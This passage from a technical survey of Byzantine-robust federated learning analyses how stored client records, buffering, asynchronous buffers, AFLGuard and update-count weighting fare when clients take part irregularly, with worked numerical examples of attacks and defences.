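The theorem assumes that every client reports in the first round, so each has an initial record. This is feasible for a group of hospitals but not for a network of phones. If missing records start at zero instead, the zeros can override the real records. Suppose the server uses the median, all honest gradients are positive, and the five Byzantine clients among the 25 send negative values. The median then stays at or below zero until 13 honest clients have reported, which takes about ten rounds at $\pi = 0.1$.

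As with client momentum, old records cause error even when they come from honest clients. If the model has moved a distance $d$ since a client's last gradient, the true gradient may have changed by up to $Ld$. Honest clients with identical data then have different records because they computed them on different models, and these differences can make Byzantine records harder to detect.

### When participation probabilities differ

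DeMoA's shrinking factor contains $\pi$, which the server has to know and which has to be the same for all honest clients. This holds if the server tosses the coins and every invited client replies. Suppose instead that client $i$ really takes part with probability $\pi_i$. Its record then averages

$$\frac{\pi_i}{\pi}\,\nabla F_i ,$$

if its gradient is constant. Let the server assume $\pi = 0.25$. A phone that is present 5% of the time has a record averaging a fifth of its gradient, and a phone present half the time has one averaging twice its gradient.

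This brings back the bias that MIFA removed. In the example with best values at 0 and 10, plain averaging of DeMoA's records moves the model toward 0.53 when the minority is present half as often, the same value as federated averaging without a store. Using a separate $\pi_i$ for each client would correct the bias if the server could estimate these values, but availability changes with the time of day, and phones that rarely participate provide little data.

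Under the theorem's assumptions, Byzantine clients gain nothing by always being present, because the robust rule already allows for arbitrary vectors from them in every round. The danger comes from honest clients staying away for longer than $\pi$ implies. The argument below is inferred from the update rule, and Otsuka and colleagues did not test it.

Suppose that 17 of the 20 honest clients go offline for 50 rounds, for example because it is daytime where they are. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\pi = 0.1$, their records shrink from 1 to 0.08. The other three honest clients have records of 1, and the five Byzantine clients send −1 in every round. Byzantine records are still a fifth of the total but are now among the longest. An average that clips every record to a length of at most 1 gives −0.03, so the model moves slightly in the wrong direction. The median gives 0.08, which has the right sign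 but is so small that training almost stops.

If the server kept the old records at full length, the clipped average would be 0.6 and the median 1, but it would be using 17 gradients that are all 50 rounds old. This is harmless if the model has hardly moved. If the model has already passed the point those gradients were leading to, they push it too far. The server therefore has to choose between reducing the influence of absent honest clients and giving their outdated gradients full weight.

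An attacker could exploit the fading by jamming honest clients' connections, because each missed round shrinks the honest records while the Byzantine records stay fresh. The theorem covers attackers who tailor their messages to DeMoA, but not attackers who also change how often honest clients participate. Otsuka and colleagues consider mimicry the closest to an adaptive attack in their experiments, and they leave attacks designed to target the stored records to future work.

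### Skipping small rounds and buffering

A server can avoid storing a record for every client by waiting until it has enough new updates. Maric and Abbas simulated two ways of doing this with 200 clients, 15% of them Byzantine, and $\pi = 0.03$, so an average round has six participants. The server used the coordinate-wise median, and Byzantine clients flipped the signs of their updates. In the first method, the server skips any round with fewer than eight participants. In the second, buffering, it keeps the updates from small rounds and aggregates them once it has at least eight.

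Without buffering or skipping small rounds, the squared error of the parameters stayed near $10^{-2}$, with occasional jumps. Skipping small rounds made the error decline smoothly, but it took nearly all of the 300 rounds to approach its final level. Buffering reduced the error about as fast at first as using every round did, and it avoided the later jumps.

The difference in speed follows from the binomial distribution of the number of participants per round. Only about 25% of rounds have eight or more participants, so a server that skips the rest moves the model about 76 times in 300 rounds. With buffering, the server has enough updates after 1.8 rounds on average and moves the model about 163 times. The model stays fixed while the server collects updates, so buffered updates are not out of date.

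A minimum of eight is too low to eliminate the poisoning events, although Maric and Abbas say that it did. At least half of the participants are Byzantine in about 1% of the rounds that pass the minimum, compared with about 5% of all rounds. Over 300 rounds, the server has about a 55% chance of using at least one such round. At the threshold of 0.33 that they use elsewhere in the paper, about one in ten accepted rounds is exposed to poisoning.

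As in the paper's earlier training simulation, there is no run with only honest clients, so some of the improvement may come from less sampling noise. Accepted rounds average about nine participants and buffered batches have 11, compared with six in an ordinary round.

For Krum, Maric and Abbas recommend at least $2f+3$ participants, with $f$ set to the expected number of Byzantine ones. That value of $f$ is too low because a round can contain more Byzantine clients than expected. If 15% of clients are Byzantine, a round of eight contains 1.2 of them on average but three or more about 10% of the time, and Krum's original proof covers only two among eight participants. For the same Byzantine fraction, 300 aggregations and a 1% risk, FedRo's formula gives a safer minimum of 37 updates. At $\pi = 0.03$, buffering would collect that many in six or seven rounds, while a single round would almost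 never have them.

### Counting clients, not updates

Buffering can also correct for Byzantine clients that are present more often than honest ones, if the server counts each client only once. It then works like the seven-round deadline described earlier, which lowered the Byzantine share from 53% to 18% in the federation of 100 clients, 10 of them Byzantine and always present. If the server instead aggregates every update it collects in those seven rounds, the share stays at 53%.

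A minimum of eight updates would be useless because the ten Byzantine clients alone would reach it in the first round. The server should wait for updates from 21 different clients, which guarantees an honest majority.

Buffering also prevents Byzantine clients from nearly halting training by not participating, which they can do when the server skips rounds with too few clients. If they don't participate, the server still usually receives updates from 21 different honest clients within three rounds, though it has to wait much longer if most phones are offline until evening.

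Unlike client momentum, buffering does not reduce gradient noise over longer periods. The server discards each batch after using it, so a small shift that Byzantine clients repeat in every batch can still accumulate.

### Asynchronous training

In asynchronous training, the server uses each gradient as it arrives, so clients don't have to wait for each other. But fast clients send many more gradients than slow ones, and a Byzantine client can send them faster than any honest client by skipping the computation.

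*Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* introduced BASGD, which restores a form of round by sorting clients into groups. The server assigns each client to one of a fixed number of buffers and averages the gradients that reach each buffer. When every buffer contains at least one gradient, the server applies a robust rule to the buffer averages, updates the model and empties the buffers. A Byzantine client corrupts only one buffer however many gradients it sends, so it gains little from sending them quickly. The server needs more than twice as many buffers as there are Byzantine clients.

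The server must wait for the slowest buffer to fill before it can update the model. If 25 clients, 5 of them Byzantine, are divided among 11 buffers of two or three clients each, and every client reports in a tenth of time slots, the last buffer takes about 14 slots on average to fill. Waiting for any 11 different clients would take about six slots. If both clients in a two-client buffer are Byzantine and send nothing, training stops until the server reassigns clients to buffers.

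Zeno++ and AFLGuard avoid waiting by comparing each gradient with one that the server computes on its own data. Zeno++ accepts a client's gradient if it points sufficiently in the same direction as the server's. AFLGuard, which Fang, Liu and colleagues introduced in 2022, accepts a gradient $g_i$ if

$$\|g_i - g_0\| \le \lambda\,\|g_0\| ,$$

where $g_0$ is the server's gradient and $\lambda$ is a limit that the operator chooses. Suppose the server's gradient is 1 and $\lambda = 0.5$. Among the five numbers of the first example, treated here as gradients, AFLGuard would accept 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. It would reject −9, but also the honest 0.4.

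Both methods evaluate each gradient separately, so they do not depend on an honest majority or on which other clients are online. They need suitable data on the server, which raises the same difficulties as in FLTrust and BANT. They also do not limit how often a client contributes. In the AFLGuard example, a Byzantine client could send a gradient of 0.5 a thousand times an hour, and the server would accept it each time, although honest gradients average 1.0.

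Dahan and Levy (2024) address unequal speeds by weighting each client in the robust rule by the number of updates it has sent. The server keeps one vector per client, as DeMoA does. A client that has sent 100 gradients has averaged out more noise than one that has sent four, so its vector is a better estimate and gets more weight. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the method combines this weighting with a double form of momentum and converges at the best possible rate for smooth convex problems in which all clients have the same data distribution. The analysis also confines the model's parameters to a bounded region.

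With these weights, the guarantee holds only if Byzantine clients send a minority of all updates, whatever their share of the clients. Four honest clients with ten updates each have a total weight of 40. If a Byzantine client has sent 100 updates, the weighted median of the five numbers is that client's number, −9. In the federation of 100 clients, the ten Byzantine clients that are always present send 53% of updates, so the guarantee would not apply.

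DeMoA gives every record one vote. This protects it from clients that report too often, but a newcomer's noisy record counts as much as a well-averaged one. Weighting records by their number of updates uses the honest data more efficiently but removes that protection. Such weighting suits a group of hospitals where speed depends on each hospital's computers and the main concern is a software fault. Equal votes are safer in an open federation, where an attacker can keep its clients online all day.
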